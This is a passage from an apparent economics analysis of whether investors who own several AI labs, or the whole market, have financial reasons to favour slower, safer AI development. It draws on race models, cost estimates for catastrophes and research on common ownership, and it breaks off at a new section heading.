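| Three months of partial blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26tn | $23bn | Even all of it is too little |
| A US–China conflict, counting trade losses only | $5.5tn | $55bn | 55% |
| A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4tn | $144bn | 21% |
| A fall in world output like that of 1929 to 1932 | $16.7tn | $167bn | 18% |

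Most of these figures measure lost output, only part of which would have gone to shareholders. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models a common loss as taking the same fraction of income from workers and owners. If that holds and profits are a tenth of output, a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would cost companies about $1.4 trillion, and the whole-market owner would gain about $1.6 billion from letting Lab A speed up. Profits often fall faster than wages in a slump, so companies' share of the loss may be more than a tenth, but it would have to be about a fifth to reverse the result.

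How long the damage lasts matters more than how bad the first year is. Stix and colleagues put world output at $111.3 trillion in 2025, so an accident that reduced it by 3% for one year would cost about $3.3 trillion. At a 1% probability, the expected loss is $33 billion, and the whole-market owner would object only if companies bore 90% of it. But a share price reflects many future years of profit. If the accident permanently lowered every company's profits by 3%, a stock market worth $100 trillion would lose $3 trillion, and at the same probability the expected loss of $30 billion would cancel the labs' gain. The whole-market owner therefore has a financial reason to oppose a 1% risk of permanently losing more than 3% of profits, but may accept the same risk of a severe but temporary recession.

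Damage can spread well beyond the companies an accident hits directly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money and attributes most of it to frightened consumers. Insurers also withdrew cover, which grounded airlines and stopped large building projects. A whole-market owner would bear such losses, which a one-lab owner would mostly escape. The hypothetical accident, though, destroys more than 50 times as much value as those attacks cost.

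Some estimates of harm that involves no accident are larger. The paper *Modeling Ghost GDP* puts the value at risk from AI's effect on jobs at $15–18 trillion in its mildest case and at $62–72 trillion if unemployment reaches 20%. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and much of the harm would occur even if AI developed more slowly.

The published figures therefore support premise 1 only for accidents that are very large or do lasting damage to profits. They partly support premise 2, because a general slump hurts diversified portfolios, but people bear much of the harm as workers and consumers.

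### An accident that ruins only the AI industry

Some accidents would hurt labs far more than anyone else. For instance, one lab's model might cause a disaster that leads governments to ban all the labs' products. Suppose Lab A is worth $1 trillion, all the labs together are worth $5 trillion, and speeding up adds a 1% chance of wiping out all the labs while other companies carry on as before.

The expected loss is now $50 billion, of which Lab A bears $10 billion. The one-lab owner still gains $9 billion from speeding up. The all-labs owner loses $2 billion, because the expected loss exceeds the labs' combined gain of $30 billion. The whole-market owner also loses $2 billion, so owning the rest of the economy adds no incentive for restraint in this case. In practice the two results would differ somewhat, because chip makers and cloud companies would lose customers, while companies that AI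 had threatened to replace might recover.

### Human extinction

Extinction would kill every investor and destroy every portfolio, however diversified. The three investors would still accept different risks of it, because speeding up would increase their holdings by different percentages. If the labs are worth the same as before, all companies together are worth $100 trillion and nothing goes wrong, the one-lab owner's $100 billion holding grows by 10%, the all-labs owner's $500 billion by 0.6% and the whole-market owner's $10 trillion by 0.03%.

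An investor whose wealth grows by a fraction *u* if humanity survives breaks even at an extinction probability of *u* / (1 + *u*). This probability is 9.1% for the one-lab owner, 0.6% for the all-labs owner and 0.03% for the whole-market owner. Diversification makes an investor much more cautious here, but only because the potential gain is small compared with the rest of its wealth.

These thresholds count the owner's death only as a loss of shares. A founder with everything in one lab also wants to stay alive, and would presumably refuse even a risk far below 9%. So if such a founder keeps racing, concentrated wealth is probably not the whole explanation. The founder may doubt the risk is real or believe rivals will take it anyway.

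The whole-market owner's caution disappears if AI makes the economy much richer. Stanford's business school describes work by the economist Charles Jones in two articles (Stanford GSB, 2026, and an earlier one). In one of his models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, which multiplies incomes more than 50-fold over 40 years, but it also brings a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Over 40 years, that risk adds up to about 33%. An investor who multiplied the gain by the chance of survival would still expect to end up more than 30 times richer, and would accept the gamble. The case for racing is weaker if slower development would also bring most of that growth.

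Diversified investors may also miss much of the gain. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an AI breakthrough that, if humanity survives, increases AI companies' share of all dividends and shrinks everyone else's. In the model, a separate group owns private AI companies that households cannot buy into, so households can hold every listed AI company and still lose ground to that group. Households therefore have less reason than the private owners to welcome the gamble, though both would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

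### Harms that no portfolio records

Stix and colleagues put the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion. They averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion that values each life at $50,000. At $1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would come to $8,000 trillion. The value placed on a life would not affect the sum for a whole-market owner, because that sum includes only companies. Stix and colleagues also put the cost of a pandemic that kills between a quarter and about a third of humanity at $120 trillion, which is $50,000 for each death and excludes lost profits.

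Economists who ask what society should pay to avoid extinction do count lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a tiny risk, especially if the planner valued the future nearly as much as the present. Jones's figure of 8% of GDP is an average over very different results. Stanford GSB reports that the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of his 10 million simulations, either because the risk was negligible or because spending would not have reduced it.

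Smaller harms can also have little effect on the portfolio's value. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), for an AI risk to affect share prices across the market, it has to affect many companies at once and change either the profits investors expect or the return they demand. An accident that killed thousands of people in a place with few listed companies might meet neither condition.

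Some harms would even bring in revenue for companies that the whole-market owner holds. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of one scenario in which an AI email assistant gradually makes people more anxious. They assumed that it gives 2.74 million more American adults an anxiety disorder and put the extra medical costs at $6.32 billion a year. Part of that money would go to drug makers and hospital companies in the owner's portfolio.

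### All the labs, or the whole economy

In the original example, the one-lab owner gains $10 billion and the whole-market owner loses $5 billion. Of that $15 billion difference, $7 billion comes from owning the rival labs and $8 billion from owning everything else. The part of the portfolio argument about competition between labs requires only an investor who owns all of them. Such an investor gains nothing when one lab takes business from another, and has reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses as its benchmark a coordinated pace that maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores losses elsewhere, which is in effect the pace this investor would choose. But this investor would also accept $80 billion of expected damage to other companies for a joint gain of $30 billion to the labs.

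The argument about damage to the rest of the economy applies only to investors who have enough invested there. Someone who owns 10% of every lab has to own more than 3.75% of all other companies before the expected damage outweighs the gain. If the chip and cloud companies gain $60 billion and the investor owns 10% of them too, that threshold rises to 11.25%. An index fund that holds the same fraction of every company would then fall below the threshold, because reaching it requires owning a larger fraction of the ordinary economy than of the AI industry.

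An investor who owns everything except the lab that is speeding up has the strongest financial motive for restraint. If Lab A is private and every other company is listed, a fund with 10% of the listed market loses $15 billion when Lab A speeds up, or $9 billion with the chip and cloud gain included. But the fund has no shares in Lab A to vote. OpenAI is the nearest real case, although Microsoft's stake gives index funds an indirect interest in it.

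## Winner-take-all prizes and the incentive to race

An investor who owned only Lab A gained when it won customers from its rivals, but an investor who owned every lab equally did not. The more a lab can take from its rivals by being first, the more these two investors disagree. In a winner-take-all market, the first company earns nearly everything. Economists have modelled AI development as a race for such a prize, with the risk of a disaster that would harm the winner and losers alike.

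The modelling began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model for firms. In the model, precautions slow a firm down, and an unsafe winner may cause a disaster. Enmity, *E*, measures how much a firm loses when a rival wins. If a firm values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, it values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *E*.

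An investor's enmity, *E*, depends on which labs it owns. *E* is 1 for an investor that owns a single lab, if that lab becomes worthless when it loses. *E* is 0 for an investor with equal stakes in all the labs, because the investor owns part of the winner whichever lab wins. Suppose one of three equal labs can raise its chance of winning from a third to a half by letting the chance of a safe outcome fall from 99% to 90%. This raises the expected payoff for an investor that owns only that lab from 0.33 to 0.45, but lowers it for an investor that owns all three equally from 0.99 to 0.90.

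### The terms of Li Gan's race

The economist Li Gan quantifies the prize in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs uses a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, for research into stronger models, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers. A lab that chooses a larger research share reaches the end of the takeoff (month *T*) sooner, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

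A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. The hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe can occur, adds up over the takeoff to a total *H*, so the probability of no catastrophe is exp(−*H*). When all *N* labs move at the same pace, each produces 1/*N* of that total.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Lab *n*'s chance of winning is

pₙ = exp(−κTₙ) / (the sum of exp(−κT) over all the labs)

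Here κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. If κ is zero, every lab is equally likely to win, no matter when it arrives. If κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075 a month, so a lab with a one-year lead over two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

Lab *n*'s payoff combines these parts:

Uₙ = exp(−H) × exp(−rTₙ) × (B + Πpₙ)

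The first factor is the chance of survival. The second discounts later payoffs at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month. *B* is what each lab is worth if it survives without the prize, and Π (capital pi) is the prize. The prize's share of the industry's final value is π = Π / (Π + *NB*), which Gan sets at one half. With three labs, that makes the prize worth 3*B*, so the winner ends up with 4*B* and each loser still has *B*.

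### The price of one more month

The last symbol, *V*, is the value of a month, defined as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. If *V* is 1%, a month's delay by every lab lowers *H* by 0.01.

Suppose one of three evenly matched labs considers finishing a month later. Discounting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning also drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces its expected payoff by another 2.5%, because the prize is 3*B* and the lab's total expected payoff is 2*B*. In return, total hazard falls by only *V*/3, since the lab produces a third of the danger. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be about 8.3% or more.

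A racing lab accepts the month's delay if *V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing condition in the table. A common rule delays every lab together, so no lab's odds of winning change. The industry loses only *r* and gets the whole reduction in hazard.

| Who decides | Accepts a month's delay if | With three labs |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all labs | V ≥ r | 0.25% a month |
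| A lab whose speed doesn't affect the prize | V ≥ Nr | 0.75% a month |
| A racing lab | V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% a month |

The increase from 0.25% to 0.75% is the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize.

Gan does not discuss shareholders, but an investor that held stakes in all the labs and controlled them would choose the same pace as the common rule. It would apply the same 0.25% hurdle even if it controlled only one of three evenly matched labs. Delaying that lab by a month would cost the investor *r* on a third of its holdings and reduce the hazard to all of them by *V*/3. If the delay made that lab less likely to win, the prize would only move to another of the investor's holdings.

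The common rule includes only the labs' own losses, so an investor whose other assets would also be destroyed has reason to be more patient. If the labs made up 5% of the investor's wealth, and the other 95% gained nothing from an earlier finish, the hurdle would be 5% of *r*, or 0.0125% a month. Owning all the labs already accounts for most of the drop from 8.3% to 0.0125%, but only because every catastrophe in the model destroys the labs.

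### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan then calculates how fast labs would move with each force present or absent. The 37-month figure in the table follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

| Case | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
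| Contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The near-halt under the common rule also depends on leaving revenue from customers during the takeoff out of the payoff. Without that revenue, waiting reduces the payoff to the labs by only about 3% a year. Even an investor who required 12% a year would have a hurdle of about 1% a month, far below the racing hurdle.

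How much of the danger can be attributed to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much safety benefit to offset any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

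The contest matters less when the hazard is lower. Gan also recalculates the results with the probability of catastrophe under racing set at 25%. The common rule lowers that probability to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for more than half.

The contest's large role at 75% is partly a result of how Gan chose κ. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set κ so that this would be their best choice. Anything else that makes real labs hurry, such as a founder's doubts about the danger, would therefore be counted as an effect of the prize.

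If the danger at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past 50% research, even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Because the value of a month is proportional to cumulative hazard in these cases, an owner of all the labs would still want them to go slower unless the danger was below about 4%. Such an owner would therefore object to the pace labs would choose without a prize if the danger was between roughly 4% and 12%.

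### Restraint by one lab, and safety without slowness

An investor who influences one lab can reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds every lab. In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab cuts its research to the coordinated level of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

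When one of several evenly matched labs shows a little restraint, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. They slow down too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case the two are equal, so rivals do not respond. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go slowly. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, rivals should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down as well. A shareholder who wants to restrain one lab would need to know which result applies.

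Asking labs to do more safety work is easier than asking them to slow down, and it helps, but labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If every lab in Gan's model raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would be 4% if labs used the same share for safety and a common rule set the pace. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, in which several labs promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed.

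### Racing for a prize not worth winning

Firms may race even when they expect the result to be bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size below which firms have a positive expected payoff from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Above that size, they race even though their expected payoff is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

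Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives this situation a name, the "suicide region", and a simple derivation. Two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability *q* it is safe and worth *W*, of which the follower gets a fraction *S* and the leader the rest. Otherwise each suffers a loss *D*. The two payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)qW − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqW − (1 − q)D

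The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Deploying first is better whenever *W* exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*q*], no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose two rivals are racing to build AGI that is worth $1 trillion, costs $100 billion to deploy and is 90% likely to be safe. The follower gets nothing, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $10 trillion. The leader expects to lose $200 billion and the follower $1 trillion, so both would rather lead. If a catastrophe cost each of them $20 trillion, the expected losses would rise to $1.2 trillion and $2 trillion, but leading would still be better by $800 billion.

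Tan compares these rivals with a social planner who adds the two payoffs together, as an owner of both companies would. In the example, that owner expects to lose $1.2 trillion if either lab deploys and nothing if neither does. It would wait to deploy until AGI was worth about $2.3 trillion, whereas the separate rivals start competing to deploy at about $111 billion. The expected loss does not cancel out for a joint owner because, if it doesn't deploy, nobody does.

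Sharing the prize has a similar effect. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears once the follower is guaranteed about 48% of the value. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the gains from AGI. For an investor with equal stakes in both labs, the prize is already split evenly, though this changes the labs' behaviour only if the investor controls them.

Beliefs about safety can strengthen the incentive to race. Suppose a lab thinks its own system is 92% likely to be safe and its rival's 90%, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The lab then expects losses to be $200 billion lower if it goes first. That difference grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the lab most worried about disaster may be the most eager to win. An owner of both labs could let the safer one proceed and hold the other back.

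### Why rivals might slow down anyway

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one side doesn't deploy now, the other will, at the same level of safety. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop this assumption in two papers, and in both, greater danger can restrain the race.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks at Davos in January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits may rise as they advance. A firm whose rival has stopped gains from continuing as long as its profits grow faster, in percentage terms, than the disaster rate. Once this no longer holds for two equally advanced firms, each would stop if the other did.

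If both firms can immediately see each other stop, neither goes beyond that point, because each knows that its rival will stop when it does. But the technology still advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, so removing the competition would not remove all the danger. If each firm takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other will probably never stop.

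In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and restart. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and there is danger only when the leading firm is above it. A firm's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β (beta) for each unit of its rival's. The result depends on how the hazard of racing, expressed as a single constant rate, compares with two cutoffs.

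| Hazard of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race at full speed in all circumstances |

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

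An owner of both firms would matter most in this middle range. If it kept the two firms level, it would earn more from pacing than from racing whenever the hazard exceeded the lower cutoff, so it would choose pacing where separate firms might not. Below that cutoff, it would race, as separate firms would. The range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it widens as one firm's progress does more damage to the other.

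Secrecy can undo the cooperation, because a firm that speeds up internally builds a lead before its rival can respond. The lead grows with the delay between internal progress and public release. When hazards are moderate, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it. A large shareholder who learned of progress only when a model was released would be no better informed than a rival.

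### How much of the market does the winner take?

The models differ most in their assumptions about the loser. Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because AGI would give the leader economic and military dominance. In Gan's main case, a losing lab is worth a quarter as much as the winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when two firms that are level advance together, both earn more. None of the three assumptions is based on data about the labs' customers.

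Deals in 2026 valued xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic at $250 billion or more each, which does not fit a race that one company has already won. OpenAI started earlier, but that did not keep Anthropic out of the race. Because the valuations come from different months, they cannot show which lab was ahead at any one time.

The labs' valuations also do not prove that several of them will prosper. If three labs have equal chances of winning a single $3 trillion prize, each is worth about $1 trillion today, even though two will end up worthless. Three labs that will each keep a third of the market could have the same valuations. A breakthrough at one lab should sharply reduce the value of the others in a winner-take-all race, but in a shared market the others should keep most of their value.

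Market shares, customer switching and changes in technical lead are more direct evidence because they show how long the benefit of a head start lasts. If customers move to a better model soon after it appears and several labs take turns in the lead, κ should be low, since arriving a few months early does not settle who leads. Gan cites customers' ability to switch as a reason for an intermediate value. But a lab that can lose customers within weeks also has a strong reason to release its next model quickly, even if no lead lasts. Frequent changes of leader are therefore evidence against a permanent winner, but poor evidence that labs are under little pressure to race.

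We also can't learn much from today's sales about the prize that matters most in these models. In Gan's model, a lab wins the prize at the end of the takeoff, and in Tan's, the first to deploy AGI wins it. Several companies share the market now, but one could still come to dominate it if its AI became able to improve itself much faster than its rivals' systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether that possibility justifies racing, arguing that the upside may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

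### If several labs can prosper

If the winner in Gan's model ends up with 2*B* instead of 4*B* while the losers still keep *B*, racing labs cut research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Halving the importance of a head start gives almost the same result. So an owner of one lab has less reason to push for speed when the gap between winning and losing is smaller.

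Owning all the labs also makes less difference as the prize for speed shrinks. Setting the pace for all the labs together lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points with the large prize, 43 points with the smaller prize, and 6 points with no prize for speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the range of hazards in which a joint owner could prevent a needless race between two firms similarly narrows as β falls.

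In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe also depends on the number of racing labs. With the main prize, it is 53% for two labs, 75% for three, and 81% for four or five. Each extra lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from, and each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the shared danger. A market with room for many successful labs could therefore have a weaker contest and still be dangerous, because the hazard externality grows as ownership of the industry becomes more divided.

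The damage an accident does to the rest of the economy does not depend on who wins. In the example of Lab A, if none of the $100 billion gain came from rivals, a whole-market owner with 10% of everything would gain $10 billion from the faster release and lose an expected $8 billion elsewhere. It would now favour the release, like the one-lab and all-labs owners. Business stealing had made the faster release a bad deal for diversified investors, who have less reason to object when labs create new value instead of taking it from each other.

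## Investors who own several rival labs

In the race models, an investor with equal stakes in every lab gains nothing when one lab wins customers from another. Many real investors now own stakes in more than one lab. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, lists at least 95 investors that have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a September 2026 New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. These investors include the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund.

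WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* had counted about 90 investors in both companies in June, using the same database. They made up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. NDTV, which reported WIRED's figures, adds that almost 30 of the shared investors are private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often diversify their investments, and that many of the shared investors had also backed xAI.

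### How the rule against backing rivals broke down

Venture capital firms used to back one company in each new market. They bought a large stake, took a board seat and learned things the founders would not want a competitor to know. When Facebook listed in 2012, Accel owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board. Benchmark had 11% of Uber and a board seat when Uber listed in 2019. Some firms gave up money to avoid a conflict of interest. In 2020, Sequoia decided that the payments start-up Finix competed with Stripe, which it had also backed, and gave up its $21 million stake in Finix and its board seat, according to Analytics India Magazine.

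The labs then needed more money than investors loyal to a single lab could supply. Before Anthropic's listing, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. By comparison, Facebook had raised $2.4 billion before it went public. Funds were also afraid of missing the winner. Sound Ventures, one of the first to invest in both labs, already owned part of OpenAI when it wanted to invest in Anthropic in about 2023, and it asked both chief executives for permission.

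OpenAI tried to restore the old rule against backing rivals in 2024, while raising $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. The Information reported that OpenAI asked investors in that round not to back Anthropic, xAI, the search company Perplexity or Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The request was not contractually binding and carried no penalty. One investor who had put in a significant sum said that OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them from backing a rival.

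By February 2026, Sequoia, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was preparing to invest in Anthropic as well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in OpenAI and xAI, was in talks to add Anthropic. Some overlap was accidental, as when Iconiq, an Anthropic investor, received a stake in OpenAI because OpenAI bought Statsig, a company Iconiq had invested in. A few firms have backed only one of the two labs, with Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital choosing OpenAI and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst choosing Anthropic.

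Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares investing in several rival labs to buying an index fund of technology stocks. The funds did this to be sure of owning the winner, and there is no sign that any of them wanted a slower race. But a slower race could still benefit them, because a fund that owns two rival labs loses on one holding when the other takes its customers.

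### What the counts leave out

The PitchBook tally counts a fund that led a financing round the same as one that bought a few shares from a former employee. It doesn't record how much of each lab an investor owns, or whether the investor has voting rights or a board seat. Altimeter has described OpenAI as its biggest bet ever. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altimeter was also set to invest more than $200 million in Anthropic, which was seeking a valuation of $350 billion. At that valuation, $200 million buys about 0.06% of the company.

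Unequal stakes weaken an investor's interest in a truce. In the earlier example, Lab A's faster release adds $100 billion to its own value and takes $70 billion from its rivals. An investor with 10% of every lab would gain $3 billion. An investor with 10% of Lab A and 1% of every rival would gain $9.3 billion, almost as much as the $10 billion gained by an investor with 10% of Lab A and no stake in its rivals.

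Even prominent backers such as Menlo, Lightspeed and Iconiq each hold only 1% of Anthropic or slightly more, according to New York Times figures relayed in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). Small investors may also know little about the labs, since OpenAI shares some financial data only with backers who invest above a certain amount. Larger firms sometimes assign different partners to OpenAI and Anthropic and forbid them to share information. If this separation works, it also stops the firm from pushing both labs to follow a joint strategy.

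An investor quoted in Tiger Brokers' *Capital Shows No Allegiance* said that people no longer see much harm in backing both companies as long as the investing firm has no board seat. The old rule against backing rivals therefore seems to have weakened partly because these investors have so little influence, whereas the portfolio argument depends on investors having a lot of it.

### Why shared owners might soften rivalry

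The theory of common ownership goes back to a 1984 paper by the economist Julio Rotemberg. It assumes that managers try to increase the value of their shareholders' whole portfolios, including any shares in competitors. A company then values a dollar of a rival's profit at some fraction of a dollar of its own. Economists call that fraction the profit weight:

κ = Σ(control × stake in the rival) / Σ(control × stake in the company)

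Both sums run over all the company's shareholders. Control means influence over the company's decisions, and a stake is a share of profits. The company ignores its rival's profits if κ is 0 and gives them the same weight as its own if κ is 1.

*Common Ownership Around the World* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2026) calculates these weights for 61,649 companies in 49 countries, including pairs of companies in different industries as well as competitors. In 2019 the average weight was 0.16 in the United States, about 0.52 among the largest third of American companies, and less than 0.01 in the euro area. The calculation assumes that each share gives its owner the same amount of control, which is wrong for most of the labs.

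A made-up lab shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose ten funds each own 1.5% of Lab A and 1.5% of Lab B.

| Who owns the other 85% of Lab A | Who has control | Weight on Lab B's profits |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small shareholders | One vote per share | About 1 |
| Founders with 12%, small shareholders with 73% | One vote per share, founders acting together | 0.14 |
| The same | Founders have 61% of votes, and control is proportional to votes | 0.01 |
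| The same | Founders have 61% of votes, and the majority decides everything | 0 |

In the first row, funds that together own only 15% of Lab A make it treat Lab B's profits as its own, because the formula gives almost no control to people with tiny holdings. That effect seems too large, since the formula ignores whether ten funds with 1.5% each could influence managers. The last row, which assumes that the founders own no part of the rival, is closest to Anthropic's situation.

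A manager's own investments could matter more than the shareholders'. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* cites a report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was an early investor in Anthropic. If his holding is large, he has a personal reason to care how a rival does, even if no fund presses him to.

Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone (2023), in *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature*, doubt that managers behave as the theory assumes. A manager would have to know what each shareholder owns and reconcile portfolios that favour different decisions. Even an investor powerful enough to dictate the decision would need a way to punish a manager who went back to competing. Investors who also own companies in other industries may not want softer competition. Vanguard owns oil companies and airlines, so higher fuel prices help one holding and hurt another.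 In the same way, a fund that owns banks and retailers as well as labs would lose something if the labs charged those companies more for AI.

### The dispute over airline fares and managers' pay

The best-known test, published by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu in 2018, used US airline fares from 2001 to 2014. They compared each airline's average quarterly fare on each route with a measure of how much the airlines on that route shared owners. For each airline and each of its rivals on the route, the measure multiplies their two market shares by the weight the airline puts on the rival's profits, then adds up the results. If two airlines each have half of a route, the route's standard concentration score is 0.5. If each airline puts a weight of 0.2 on the other's profits, common ownership adds 0.1 to the score. A weight of 1 would add 0.5, bringing the total to 1, the score of a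 monopoly.

Azar and his co-authors controlled for ordinary market concentration and for lasting differences between routes and airlines, and found higher fares where common ownership was higher. Funds might have bought airlines whose fares were about to rise, so the researchers also examined BlackRock's 2009 merger with Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' airline shares for reasons unrelated to airlines.

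Critics pointed out that market shares are part of the measure, and that fares and market shares affect each other. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone concluded from a placebo test that the market shares, rather than the ownership figures, produced the link with fares. A group led by Pauline Kennedy estimated a model taken directly from the theory and did not find the effect. Azar and his co-authors published a rebuttal to the placebo test, and the critics replied. Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry questioned the use of investor mergers in many such studies. Companies affected by the BlackRock merger tended to be growing faster than companies in other industries and did better after the 2008–2009 financial crisis, so researchers making a simple comparison could mistake the recovery for an effect of common ownership.

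The 2023 review found that most studies reported some effect, but the newest studies with the most credible methods gave relatively little evidence of weaker competition. Each of its three authors also co-wrote one of the critiques, so they are hardly neutral. But the merit of the objection about market shares does not depend on who makes it, and economists had recognised the problem for decades.

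Delayed generic drugs are a closer parallel to a delayed AI model than airline fares are. The review lists one study that found fewer generic drugs entering the market when their makers shared owners with the brand-name company. Another study, which relied on the BlackRock merger, found that more patent lawsuits in such cases were settled on terms that delayed generic entry.

Common owners could also affect competition without asking companies to do anything. In a 2023 paper, Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz argued that investors who own rivals put less pressure on companies to tie managers' pay to performance. Managers with weaker incentives let costs rise, which leads to higher prices and lower output. They studied companies in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined the index, which increases the overlap in the companies' owners.

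The law professor David Walker doubts this explanation because most of a manager's incentive comes from shares and options they already own, which a pay committee can't change quickly. The theory also predicts that committees will tie pay to beating competitors less often, which would be easy to do, but the practice has become more common. Some funds do vote as the theory predicts, however. Charoenwong, Ni and Ye (2025), in *Active Mutual Fund Common Owners’ Returns and Proxy Voting Behavior*, found that active funds with more common ownership were more likely to oppose pay proposals that strengthened managers' incentives, and to support directors who already sat on a competitor's board. They also found that the tenth of funds with the most common ownership earned 1 to 2% a year more than the tenth with the least, but they do not claim that common ownership caused either result.

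### What a fund with 1 to 2% of a lab can do

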